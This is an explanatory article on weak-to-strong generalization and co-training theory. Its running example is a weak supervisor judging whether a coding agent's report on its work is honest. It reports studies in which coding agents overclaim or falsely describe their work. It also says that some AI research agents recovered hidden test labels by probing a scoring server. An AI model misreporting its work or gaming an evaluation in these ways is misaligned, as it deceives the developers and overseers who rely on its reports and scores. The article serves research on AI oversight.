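# When weak supervision on easy features can teach correct behavior on hard ones

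## What does it mean for easy checks to teach hard behavior?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on the judgments of a less capable supervisor and ends up better at the task than the supervisor. AI safety researchers study it because people can check only part of the work they hand to AI systems. Anyone can tell whether a chatbot answered a simple question, but almost nobody can review a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses that code as an example of work beyond human supervision. A model that learns from judgments on simple cases will also act in hard ones.

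Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, described the default in current practice as training a model where developers can verify its answers, then using it where they can't and hoping that it works out. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, by Ansh, compares two broad ways to improve on this. Scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor, for example by giving a human rater an AI model's critique of each answer. Weak-to-strong methods leave the supervisor unchanged and try to make the model learn the right behavior from imperfect labels. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments conceded that using such methods where nobody can check the answers involves a "leap of faith on generalization," and that developers should expect a superhuman model to know when they are taking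 it. A theory of when easy checks teach hard behavior would reduce how much developers have to take on faith.

The weak teacher is the limited supervisor, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a smaller model. The strong student is the more capable model that learns from the teacher's labels. These labels are called pseudolabels because they may be wrong.

### A supervisor reads a coding agent's report

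Suppose a supervisor must decide whether a coding agent's report on its own work is honest. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, and it usually ends by reporting what it did to the developer who assigned the task. "Honest" here means only that the report matches the work, so even an accidental mismatch makes a report dishonest.

AI agents often misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. The agent skipped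 at least one file entirely in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the skipped files.

The supervisor in the example has one simple tool, a log that a program writes automatically when it runs the project's tests. The easy feature is whether the report agrees or conflicts with this log, which both teacher and student can use to tell the right label. The hard feature is whether the report describes the code accurately, which only a very able reader can tell. A report may have both features, one, or neither.

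| Kind of point | Sample report | Test log | Code | Does the weak teacher label it well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | "The date parser now handles leap years, and all tests pass." | Two leap-year tests failed | The parser still gives every February 28 days | Yes |
| Easy-only | "I ran the full test suite twice before finishing." | One run only | Would look the same either way | Yes |
| Hard-only | "The database tables now exist before any other component looks for them." | No test covers this | The setup routine discards every command that should create a table | No |
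| Neither | "I read the documentation of both libraries before choosing one." | Silent | Silent | No |

The hard-only sample simplifies a case from Yang and colleagues. An agent added calls to a database setup routine and reported that the tables would now exist. But the routine discarded every block of database commands because each one began with a comment. The user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Honest reports fall into the same four rows. For example, a report that a parser handles leap years is an honest overlap point if the parser does handle them and the log shows the leap-year tests passing.

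This division into four comes from Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They write ε₁ for the teacher's error rate on points that carry the easy feature and ε₂ for its error rate on the rest, and they assume that ε₁ is much smaller than ε₂. ε₁ can still be above zero, because a test suite can pass while the report is false. Some of the overstated successes that Yang and colleagues collected came with genuine edits and passing checks. On hard-only reports, the teacher has little evidence to use. A teacher who believes every report that the log does not contradict will mark all the false hard-only reports as honest.

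The example also needs a student that can read the hard feature, and current models can do much of this. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra and gave it each report together with the record of the agent's work. It scored 93% macro-F1, which averages performance on the faithful and the unfaithful reports. They scored the detector against human annotations, so the result covers reports that a careful person with the full record could judge. It doesn't show how well a model reads reports that no person can judge.

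### How a label could travel from the log to the code

The hope is that a student trained on labels based on the log will learn to judge reports by the code. The teacher sees two failed tests in the log for the leap-year report and labels the report "dishonest." The student trains on the report, the log, the code and that label. Over thousands of overlap points, the labels match whether the code does what the report claims just as well as they match the log. A student that can read code can therefore lower its training error by using the code. If it does, it has a rule that still works when the log doesn't reveal the problem, and it can call the database report dishonest even though its teacher would have passed it.

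Only overlap points can teach the student the hard feature. Easy-only points don't contain it. Hard-only points do, but in Shin and colleagues' model the teacher's labels on them are too noisy for the student to learn anything useful. The amount of data available for learning the hard feature is therefore the number of overlap points, not the size of the whole training set. This is why Shin and colleagues focus on overlap density, the share of training examples that are overlap points. Similar reasoning appeared in 1998 in co-training, a method in which two learners use different features of the same examples and label data for each other.

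Reports of this kind may well be common. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed those defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. So a false claim that anyone can check against the record of opened files tends to accompany missed defects that take skill to find.

The argument has a gap, because the teacher's labels are consistent with the student learning the hard feature but don't require it. On every overlap point, the log alone predicts the label, so a student can fit the teacher perfectly without using the code.

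The student may be a separate model that judges reports, or the coding agent itself, if the developer rewards and penalizes its reports according to the teacher's labels. In that case, an agent that learned only to match the log would keep writing false reports about things the log doesn't cover.

### The 2023 experiments and their measure

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied this question experimentally by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained three models for each task. First, they fine-tuned (trained further) a small pretrained model on correct labels to get the weak teacher. The teacher then labeled a fresh set of examples, and they fine-tuned a large model on these pseudolabels to get the strong student. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the original large model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling, a proxy for the large model's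 full ability on the task.

They summarized the outcome in one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 15/30, or one half. A student that does no better than its teacher gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. The score is negative when the student does worse than its teacher, as happened on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition.

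PGR averages over all test examples, so for the coding agent it can be well above zero even when the student has learned nothing about the reports that can't be checked against the log. Suppose half of the reports can be checked this way. The teacher gets 70% of those right and 50% of the rest, for 60% overall. The student gets 100% and 50%, for 75% overall, and the ceiling model gets 100% and 80%, for 90% overall. PGR is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or one half.

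The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 language tasks, including tests of ethics and commonsense reasoning, students almost always beat their teachers. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with a PGR near zero for the smallest teachers and above 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

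Plain training on the labels also taught the student some of the teacher's errors. For large gaps between the two models, accuracy on the true task often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Burns and colleagues countered this with an auxiliary confidence loss. It replaces the teacher's label, as the training target, with a weighted mix:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no

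The weight α grows from zero early in training, up to 0.75 for the largest students, so the student can increasingly keep its own answer when it disagrees with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The rounding threshold adjusts so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits the balanced tasks in the experiment but would not suit a task such as finding dishonest reports when only one in a hundred is dishonest.

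Results were much worse for reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use their scores to train the assistant. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much weaker. Further training on the text of the answers, without the preference labels, added about 10 to 20 percentage points. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called reward modeling the task he really cared about and took the result as some evidence that training on human ratings will stop scaling once models become more capable than their raters. He added that this is an argument by analogy, because people differ from small models. Judging an agent's report is more like reward modeling than like a commonsense quiz, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the running example.

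Even the good results may overstate how well the method works. Burns and colleagues noted that their large models had probably seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining, which makes the right concept easy to bring out. They also noted that a future model will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may copy its human teacher's errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

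### Where the measure stands in 2026

AI agents can now optimize PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The teacher and student were small, at about half a billion and four billion parameters respectively. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on new tasks, the agents' best method scored 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse.

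The gain disappeared when Wen and colleagues adapted one of the agents' top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their way of eliciting the model's own preferences was too crude, since they tried only a forced choice between two answers.

The agents could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and the server computed PGR from correct labels. No supervisor of hard work has this aid. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a tuning set. Some agents recovered hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, though Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found such tricks. The PGR of 0.97 shows that the student had the knowledge and that some training method could bring it out with almost no loss. But a supervisor would need correct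 labels to pick that method for the database report, and those labels are missing.

The problem remains on research agendas. In *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that the 2023 methods often gave no useful signal for reward models, and asks for methods that work on long or otherwise hard-to-supervise tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) use a related fraction in newer work on automated research, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They measure how much a method closes the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score on public safety benchmarks, with an objective test replacing the weak teacher.

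### Wrong labels, and correct labels on easy cases only

A supervisor who meets a report that the log does not settle can guess or abstain, and the student then faces different problems.

If the supervisor guesses "honest," the false hard-only reports in the training set get the wrong label. A student that judges by the code will disagree with those labels and so have a higher training error than one that copies the supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their students did better because they trained briefly on limited data, and because the larger ones were poor at fitting a small model's mistakes.

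If the supervisor abstains, only overlap and easy-only reports remain, and their labels are correct except when a log is occasionally misleading. Burns and colleagues call this case easy-to-hard generalization, where a model is trained on correctly labeled easy examples and tested on harder ones. Training no longer penalizes a student for judging by the code where the code is informative, but it doesn't reward this either, because a student that looks only at the log fits the same labels equally well.

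Ansh mentions that a weak labeler might still do well by abstaining, but the evidence from 2023 is less encouraging. When Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20% of labels in which the teacher was most confident, the student improved if the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but the benefit was gone by 70 to 80%. Discarding doubtful labels tends to discard hard examples too. Correct labels on easy examples alone also fell short in their tests. On the language tasks, accuracy generally rose as they let harder examples into the training set, and in chess, training on easy puzzles brought no gain on the hardest ones.

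## What did co-training prove about two views of the same data?

Co-training needs only a few labeled examples, because its two learners label the rest for each other. The theory behind it gives conditions under which labels based on one set of features can teach a classifier to use another. Labels based on the test log would have to meet similar conditions before they could teach a classifier to use the code.

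*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced co-training as a way to sort web pages. The paper described each page through two views, the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. The phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a faculty member, and so does the phrase "my advisor" in a link to it. A program that starts with only the link phrase can collect the pages behind such links, treat them as probable faculty pages, and learn which words faculty pages contain. It can then use those words to find more faculty pages, and learn more link phrases from the links to them.

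### The algorithm and its first test

The experiment used 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. The task was to pick out the home pages of courses, which made up 22% of the set. In each of five runs, Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the program correct labels for only 12 of the others (three course pages and nine other pages). The remaining 776 pages had no labels. The program then worked as follows:

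1. It trained one classifier on the words of the labeled pages and another on the words in the links to them.
2. It drew a pool of 75 unlabeled pages at random.
3. Each classifier chose the pool page that it rated most likely to be a course page and the three that it rated least likely, and labeled them accordingly.
4. The program added these pages to the labeled set, refilled the pool and retrained both classifiers. It did this for 30 rounds.

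A third, combined classifier multiplied the probabilities from the other two. The table gives the average error rates on the test pages.

| Training | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labeled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

A program that always answered "not a course page" would be wrong 22% of the time. The link classifier barely improved, perhaps because links contain so few words. Yet it supplied half of the new labels, and the page classifier trained on them ended with about half the link classifier's error rate, a small, early case of a student outperforming its teacher. The experiment covered only one task on one dataset, and Blum and Mitchell called the results preliminary.

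### What the theory assumes

The proofs rest on two assumptions. One is that each view suffices, meaning that some rule using only the page words and some rule using only the link words would both give the right label on every page. The other is conditional independence. Once the true label is known, one view gives no further information about the other:

P(page words | link words, label) = P(page words | label)

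Blum and Mitchell found this assumption somewhat plausible at first, since the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But they also saw how strong it is. Real data rarely satisfy it. If the views are independent, every kind of course page turns up with every kind of course link. Only four ways of labeling the pages then keep the two views in agreement: the correct one, its exact reverse, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. A slight hint would be enough to pick the right one.

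For the coding agent, independence would mean that, among dishonest reports, the kind of conflict in the log doesn't help predict the kind of fault in the code. That is plainly false when the log shows a failed leap-year test and the code has a leap-year bug.

Co-training's assumptions were roughly true on the course pages, the dataset that made the method famous. Du, Ling and Zhou (2010) checked them in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, using all the correct labels. Each view alone predicted the label with about 88% accuracy or better. To test independence, they tried to predict each feature of one view from the other view, separately for each label. Their accuracy was never more than about 15 percentage points above that of guessing the feature's most common value.

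Du and colleagues also split the features of 30 other datasets into two artificial views. When they used all the correct labels to choose the split, co-training beat ordinary training on 13 datasets and lost on one. When they used only a small labeled set, it won on eight and lost on five. People use co-training because they have few labels, and Du and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably verify its assumptions with so few. A supervisor who can label only the easy cases has the same difficulty verifying them.

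### Why independence makes a bad teacher usable

Suppose the teacher sees only the log and gives the wrong label at rate α, while the student sees only the code and errs at rate e. (This α is an error rate and has nothing to do with the weight in the confidence loss.) There are two possible labels, so teacher and student disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If the views are independent, and the teacher errs equally often on honest and dishonest reports, the rates multiply:

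disagreement = α(1 − e) + (1 − α)e = α + e(1 − 2α)

Solving for the student's error gives

e = (disagreement − α) / (1 − 2α)

*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) starts from the same equation when it analyzes independent views. If a teacher's error rate is α = 0.2 and a student disagrees with it on 26% of reports, the student's error rate is e = 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1, half the teacher's. Out of 1,000 reports, the teacher gets 200 wrong and the student gets 100 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. Only the teacher is wrong on 180 reports and only the student is wrong on 80, so they disagree on 260.

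Training can use only the disagreement, since the true labels are missing. As long as α is below one half, disagreement falls whenever the student's error e falls, and it reaches its lowest value, α, when the student makes no mistakes. A student trained to match a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time will therefore become more accurate. It will need more examples than it would with clean labels, because each point of student error adds only 1 − 2α points of disagreement. In the standard bound that Wang and Zhou use, the number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2α)², which is about 2.8 times as many as with clean labels when α is 0.2 and 100 times as many when α is 0.45.

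The student can't copy the teacher's errors because nothing in the code marks them. For every kind of code that appears in dishonest reports, independence means that the teacher calls 80% of the reports with that code dishonest and wrongly passes the other 20%, so "dishonest" is always the label that fits the most examples. To reproduce the 20%, the student would have to know which reports had a misleading log, and it doesn't see the log.

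In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, the student read the same text as its teacher. A strong student that reads both the log and the code can learn to predict the teacher's mistakes from the log, so the co-training proof doesn't cover it. Removing the log from the student's input would bring the set-up closer to the one in the theorem, but the independence assumption would still have to hold.

The formula also depends on the equal error rates assumed above. Suppose half of all reports are dishonest. The teacher passes 40% of the dishonest reports and the student passes 20%, so α is again 0.2 and e is 0.1. Neither ever flags an honest report. They disagree on 44% of the dishonest reports and none of the honest ones, which is 22% overall. The formula then gives a student error of about 0.03, a third of the true 0.1. A supervisor who believes every report that the log does not contradict makes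 this kind of one-sided error.

### A teacher who misses most dishonest reports

Blum and Mitchell's main theorem allows the teacher's error rates to differ between dishonest and honest reports. If the teacher misses a share m of dishonest reports and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, it is usable when m + f < 1, which means only that it flags dishonest reports more often than honest ones. Given independent views and enough unlabeled examples, the student can then reach any desired accuracy, provided that its kind of rule can be learned from randomly mislabeled examples.

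This allows for a very poor supervisor. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports are dishonest and the supervisor flags 50 reports, 30 of them correctly. The supervisor misses 170 of the 200 dishonest reports, so m = 0.85, and wrongly flags 20 of the 800 honest ones, so f = 0.025. The sum is 0.875, which is still below one.

However, plain training, which minimizes disagreements with the supervisor's labels, would favor a student that labels every report honest over one that labels every report correctly. The first student disagrees with only the 50 flags, while the second disagrees with 190 labels, because it flags the 170 dishonest reports that the supervisor missed and clears the 20 honest ones that the supervisor flagged.

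In a longer version of their paper, Blum and Mitchell avoid this by measuring error separately among flagged and unflagged reports and adding the two shares. The student that passes everything then has a total error of 100% + 0%, or 100%. The perfect student has a lower total of 20/50 + 170/950, or about 58%. Their web page experiment was sensitive to the same issue through the number of "yes" and "no" labels that each classifier added per round. Weak-to-strong training on rare misbehavior will probably need a similar correction even if the rest of the theory holds.

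The longer version also relaxes the assumption that each view suffices. The log clearly doesn't suffice, since it is often silent about a false claim. Suppose 15% of reports have a fault that shows in both the log and the code, 10% have one that shows only in the code, 5% have a conflict in the log although the code is fine, and 70% have neither. The labels remain usable as long as

(both × neither) − (log only × code only) > 0

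which here is 0.105 − 0.005 = 0.1. The cost is a weaker signal. The gap between how often the teacher accuses bad reports and how often it accuses good ones shrinks to about 53% of what it would be if log and code always agreed.

The theorem still requires independence, which now means that the log's chance of catching a fault must not depend on the kind of fault. The log catches 60% of the faulty code in this example, so it would have to catch about 60% of setup routines that discard database commands, just as it does with date parsers. In the running example it catches none of them, because no test covers the routine. The theorem allows an insufficient log if it misses faults at random, but here which faults it misses depends on the hard feature.

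### Agreement as a test

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, showed that under independence, two classifiers can also check each other without correct labels. The disagreement equation gives the idea. Subtracting e from both sides leaves

disagreement − e = α(1 − 2e)

The right side is never negative if the student is right at least half the time. The same holds for the teacher with the roles reversed. So if both do at least that well on honest and on dishonest reports, neither can err more often than they disagree. Two such classifiers that disagree on 5% of reports each have an error of at most 5%. (With a third independent view, disagreements alone can be enough to estimate each classifier's error.)

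Dasgupta and colleagues proved a version of this bound for finite samples and for classifiers that may abstain. Unlabeled data isn't enough to distinguish a correct pair of classifiers from a pair with every label reversed, so a few correct labels are still necessary. The bound fails without independence. If a misleading log and misleading code comments tend to occur in the same reports, both classifiers can agree on the wrong label.

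They also pointed out that the 1998 paper's theorem doesn't match its algorithm. The theorem describes a single pass, in which one classifier labels data and another learns from it, while the algorithm goes back and forth for 30 rounds. Under the independence assumption, there is no clear reason for the extra rounds.

### Expansion, and why labels need several rounds

The rounds make sense under a weaker assumption, which Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, called ε-expansion. It concerns only the positive examples, here the dishonest reports. Let S₁ be the set of log patterns that the log classifier confidently takes as signs of dishonesty, and let S₂ be the same for patterns in the code. The dishonest reports are ε-expanding if, for every possible choice of S₁ and S₂,

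P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)]

with ε greater than zero. (This ε is unrelated to the teacher error rates ε₁ and ε₂.) In words, there must always be a reasonable number of reports that one classifier recognizes and the other doesn't, until one of them recognizes nearly everything. Those reports are the teaching material, because the confident classifier can label them for the other. With ε = 0.1 and both classifiers confident on 20% of dishonest reports, at least another 2% must be reports on which just one is confident, as long as neither is confident on 20% or more.

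Independence is a much stronger assumption. Suppose the log classifier recognizes only 1% of dishonest reports. Under independence, the code in that 1% is a random sample of all dishonest code. A code classifier that learns to recognize 95% of the sample will also recognize 95% of the rest, so one pass is enough. Abney proposed a milder condition, weak dependence, in 2002, but Balcan and colleagues showed that it also lets a tiny starting set expand to nearly all cases in one pass.

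Under expansion, the 1% may contain only a few kinds of faulty code. The code classifier learns those kinds and then recognizes them in some reports that the log classifier did not label. The log classifier learns new signs from these reports and uses them to provide new labels for the code classifier. Balcan and colleagues give an example in which the data in each view fall into many clusters, and each cluster in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other. The views are far from independent, but a label can still reach every cluster if the links between clusters are well spread out.

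The number of rounds needed to bring the error down to a target τ is at most of the order of

(1/ε) × log(1/τ) + 1/(ε × ρ)

where ρ is the share of dishonest reports that at least one classifier recognizes at the start. The proof has two phases. While both classifiers are confident on less than half of the dishonest reports, that share grows by at least a fixed factor per round. After that, the uncovered remainder halves every so many rounds. Weak links make both phases slower, and halving ε doubles the bound. The second term is generous, since growth by a fixed factor takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ρ) rather than 1/ρ.

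The theorem makes a weaker assumption about the data but a stronger one about the learners, which must never be confident but wrong. Each learner trains only on positive examples and answers either "dishonest" or "no opinion," and when it answers "dishonest" it must be right. Balcan and colleagues give the example of points on a plane, where the true positives fill a rectangle. A learner that draws the smallest rectangle around the positives it has seen may miss some, but it will never include a negative. A test log doesn't offer this guarantee, because some tests fail at random, and a supervisor who trusts the log will then label an honest report dishonest.

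Only the positive class has to expand. Balcan and colleagues consider this convenient when the positives have something in common, such as a topic. Dishonest reports may have less in common than honest ones, because a claim about code can be false in many unrelated ways.

### When some labels are wrong

To see what happens when learners do make confident mistakes, Balcan and colleagues gave a rough analysis, which they call heuristic. They supposed that the two views point to opposite labels in a small share η of examples, so that confidence occasionally jumps from dishonest reports to honest ones. Let c be the share of dishonest reports that the classifiers correctly accuse and w the share of honest reports that they wrongly accuse. In each round,

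growth of c = ε × c(1 − c) + η × growth of w

growth of w = ε × w(1 − w) + η × growth of c

At first c is small and w is close to zero. Correct accusations grow exponentially and wrong ones remain few, so accuracy improves. As c approaches one, few dishonest reports are left to find, but w is still growing exponentially.

If half of all reports are dishonest, accuracy rises as long as c grows faster than w. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that c grows faster while c(1 − c) is larger than w(1 − w), which holds until c + w = 1. At c = 0.9 and w = 0.05, for example, the products are 0.09 and 0.0475, so accuracy is still rising. At c = 0.97 and w = 0.1, they are 0.029 and 0.09, so accuracy is falling.

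Balcan and colleagues then ran co-training on artificial data. They created 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view and linked each cluster in one view to three in the other. With probability η, a link went to a cluster of the wrong class. For η = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at roughly the predicted point. Even with one bad link in a thousand, the wrong labels eventually spread. A supervisor would want to stop at the peak, but finding it requires estimating w, which requires some correct labels on honest reports.

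*Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets* (Pierce and Cardie, 2001) found the same kind of decline on real text. Wang and Zhou's explanation is that two classifiers grow alike as they keep labeling data for each other, until each is in effect training on its own predictions and the other can no longer correct it. In one of their experiments on the course pages, the two classifiers disagreed more and more over the first several rounds, while each was still learning from its own view, and then less and less. A single pass from a fixed teacher to a student avoids spreading errors repeatedly, but it reaches only the faults that occur directly alongside something the teacher can read.

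### A group with no link

Blum and Mitchell represented two views as a graph. The possible contents of one view are on the left, those of the other are on the right, and a line joins each pair that occurs together in the data. For the coding agent, groups of easy features are on the left and groups of hard ones are on the right. The table below is an invented example. It divides all dishonest reports by what the log shows and what is wrong with the code, and each cell with a number corresponds to a line in the graph.

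| Log | Missing edge case | Hidden errors | Hard-coded answer | Discarded database commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test | 25% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| No sign of a claimed test run | 0 | 15% | 20% | 0 |
| Skipped tests | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Nothing unusual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

Suppose the log classifier at first recognizes only failed tests, which appear in 40% of the dishonest reports. In round one, the code classifier learns from these reports to recognize missing edge cases and hidden errors. Some reports with hidden errors have no failed test but claim a test run that isn't in the log. In round two, the log classifier learns this new sign from them, and its coverage rises to 75%. In round three, the code classifier learns to recognize hard-coded answers and reaches 95% coverage. In round four, the log classifier learns to recognize skipped tests and also reaches 95%, after which neither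 classifier changes.

The discarded database commands never get a label. A classifier can learn a new group only from a report that links that group to one the other classifier already recognizes, and no report links the discarded commands to any of the three suspicious signs in the log. The commands start outside the recognized part of the graph and stay outside it, even with more rounds or more reports in the same proportions.

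The only link from this group leads to logs with nothing unusual in them. Honest reports have such logs too, so a classifier that learned to treat them as a sign of dishonesty would confidently mislabel honest reports.

The same gap violates the definition of expansion. Let S₁ contain the three suspicious signs and S₂ the three connected faults. Both classifiers are confident on 95% of dishonest reports, neither is confident on the other 5%, and there are no reports where exactly one is confident. The condition becomes 0 ≥ ε × 5%, which no positive ε satisfies. The gap could not exist under independence. Failed tests occur in 40% of dishonest reports and discarded commands in 5%, so 2% would have both, and the first round would reach the discarded commands.

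Wang and Zhou proved the general result that labels reach every example if and only if each unlabeled example connects to a labeled one through a chain in which neighboring examples are similar in at least one view. For the labels to also be correct, the correctly labeled examples must outweigh the wrongly labeled ones at each step.

Some links are too rare to help. If only one report in 10,000 connects two parts of the graph, Blum and Mitchell's analysis implies that a learner should expect to need at least 10,000 unlabeled reports to see the connection. A correct label from inside the isolated group would also solve the problem. But if the group makes up a share P of all reports, the probability that none of m randomly chosen labels fall in it is (1 − P)ᵐ. For a group of one report in a thousand and 1,000 labels, that probability is 37%. And in the running example, drawing a database report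 wouldn't be enough, because the supervisor can't judge it.

The graph depends on what the learner treats as one group. A student that grouped all four faults as instances of "the code doesn't do what the report claims" would label the discarded commands in round one. A strong language model may well group them this way, and much of the hope for weak-to-strong generalization rests on that. The co-training theorems take the groups as given and prove what follows from the links between them, so they don't show that a student will form the right groups. The version of expansion for a single strong student links examples by their similarity to each other.

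### Views can also match too well

More overlap is not always better for co-training. Blum and Mitchell mention the extreme case in which the two views are identical. Unlabeled examples may then be useless, because neither classifier can give the other new information. Something similar happens if signs in the log and faults in the code match one to one. The code classifier can learn to recognize leap-year bugs from reports that the log classifier labeled using a failed leap-year test. But it will then recognize the same reports as the log classifier, so the labels can't spread to other signs or faults.

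For two classifiers that each err on 10% of examples, Wang and Zhou's bound can show that both improve in the first round only if they start out disagreeing on more than 15% of examples. Such classifiers may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, and would disagree on 18% if their mistakes were independent. The result holds whether the disagreement comes from two views or from two learning algorithms that use the same view.

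For a weak teacher and a strong student, this means that a fault should show up in the log in some reports but not in others. If it always shows up, the teacher can already catch it without the student. The student has no reliable label to learn from if the fault never shows up, as with the database commands. A test that covered the setup routine in even a few projects would provide such labels.

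## When can a strong student correct a weak teacher's mistakes?

The co-training theorems assume two separate views and a given grouping of the examples. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a single student that takes the whole example as input, and uses similarity between examples in place of the second view. If the student treats similar examples alike, a correct label on one also affects its answers on the others.

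A student can outdo its teacher in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, the student is right on examples that the teacher labeled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it does well on examples that the teacher left unlabeled. For example, when a student judges a coding agent's reports, it corrects a pseudolabel if it recognizes a dishonest report that the teacher passed, and it expands coverage if it recognizes one on which the teacher abstained. The two effects don't always occur together, so each has its own bound.

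Earlier theory on training with rule-based labels accounted for neither effect. One bound that Lang and colleagues examined limits the student's error on labeled examples to 4α(1 − α), where α is the teacher's error rate. This is 64% for a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time. The same bound counts every unlabeled example as an error, although random guessing would get half of them right.

### Two students of a two-word rule

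The teacher in the experiment was a rule for telling positive film reviews from negative ones. It labels a review "positive" if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible," labels it "negative" if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. The data were 50,000 IMDb reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The rule labels only 6% of them.

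Lang and colleagues trained two students on these labels. One was a bag-of-words classifier, which learns a weight for each word and uses only how often each word occurs in a review. The other was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The table gives the accuracy of the rule and both students on the test reviews.

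| | Labeled negative | Labeled positive | Unlabeled negative | Unlabeled positive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word rule | 89.5% | 67.1% | abstains | abstains | – |
| Bag-of-words student | 89.5% | 67.1% | 100% | 0% | 50.1% |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5% | 69.1% | 85.8% | 74.9% | 81.8% |

The bag-of-words student copied the rule exactly and classified every unlabeled review as negative, even though the same kind of classifier reaches 84.9% when it trains on correct labels. Such a classifier can fit the rule's labels perfectly by counting "incredible" strongly in a review's favor, counting "horrible" just as strongly against it and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, so training did not push the student to use other words. The SentenceBERT student came within eight points of the 89.4% it reaches with correct labels.

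In one of the example reviews, the writer did not enjoy the film and adds, "Watching it was an incredible burden," but the rule labels the review positive. A bag-of-words student can reproduce this mistake without mislabeling reviews that say "horrible," because it can treat the two words as unrelated. SentenceBERT gives similar numbers to texts that mean the same, so "an incredible burden" should end up close to "a horrible burden," which the rule labels correctly. A linear classifier using those numbers then has difficulty giving the two reviews different labels. If most of the labels on similar reviews are right, the classifier fits the data best by getting this one right too.

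### Neighborhoods, robustness and expansion

To turn this into a theorem, Lang and colleagues consider one true label at a time. Take all the negative reviews and divide them into three sets:

- G, the reviews that the teacher labels correctly
- B, the reviews that the teacher labels wrongly
- T, the reviews that the teacher leaves unlabeled

The teacher's error rate α is the share of B in G and B together, and it must be below one half for each true label separately. A supervisor who passes every report that the log does not contradict can easily exceed this limit on dishonest reports. The supervisor in the co-training example did, missing 85% of them. If the supervisor abstains whenever the log has no evidence about a report, those missed reports move from B to T and α falls.

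An example's neighborhood is the set of examples that the researcher counts as similar to it. Lang and colleagues use fluent paraphrases as the neighbors of a film review. A student is robust at an example if it gives that example and all its neighbors the same label.

Expansion means that every sizable group in one set has enough neighbors in another. Let U be a group of unlabeled reviews. T expands into G with parameters c and q if

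(share of G that neighbors U) > c × (share of T that lies in U)

for every relevant U that makes up more than a share q of T. With c = 0.5 and q = 0.01, a group of 10% of the unlabeled reviews must have neighbors among more than 5% of the correctly labeled ones. Groups of 1% or less are exempt, which matters when the dangerous cases are rare. This is (c, q)-expansion.

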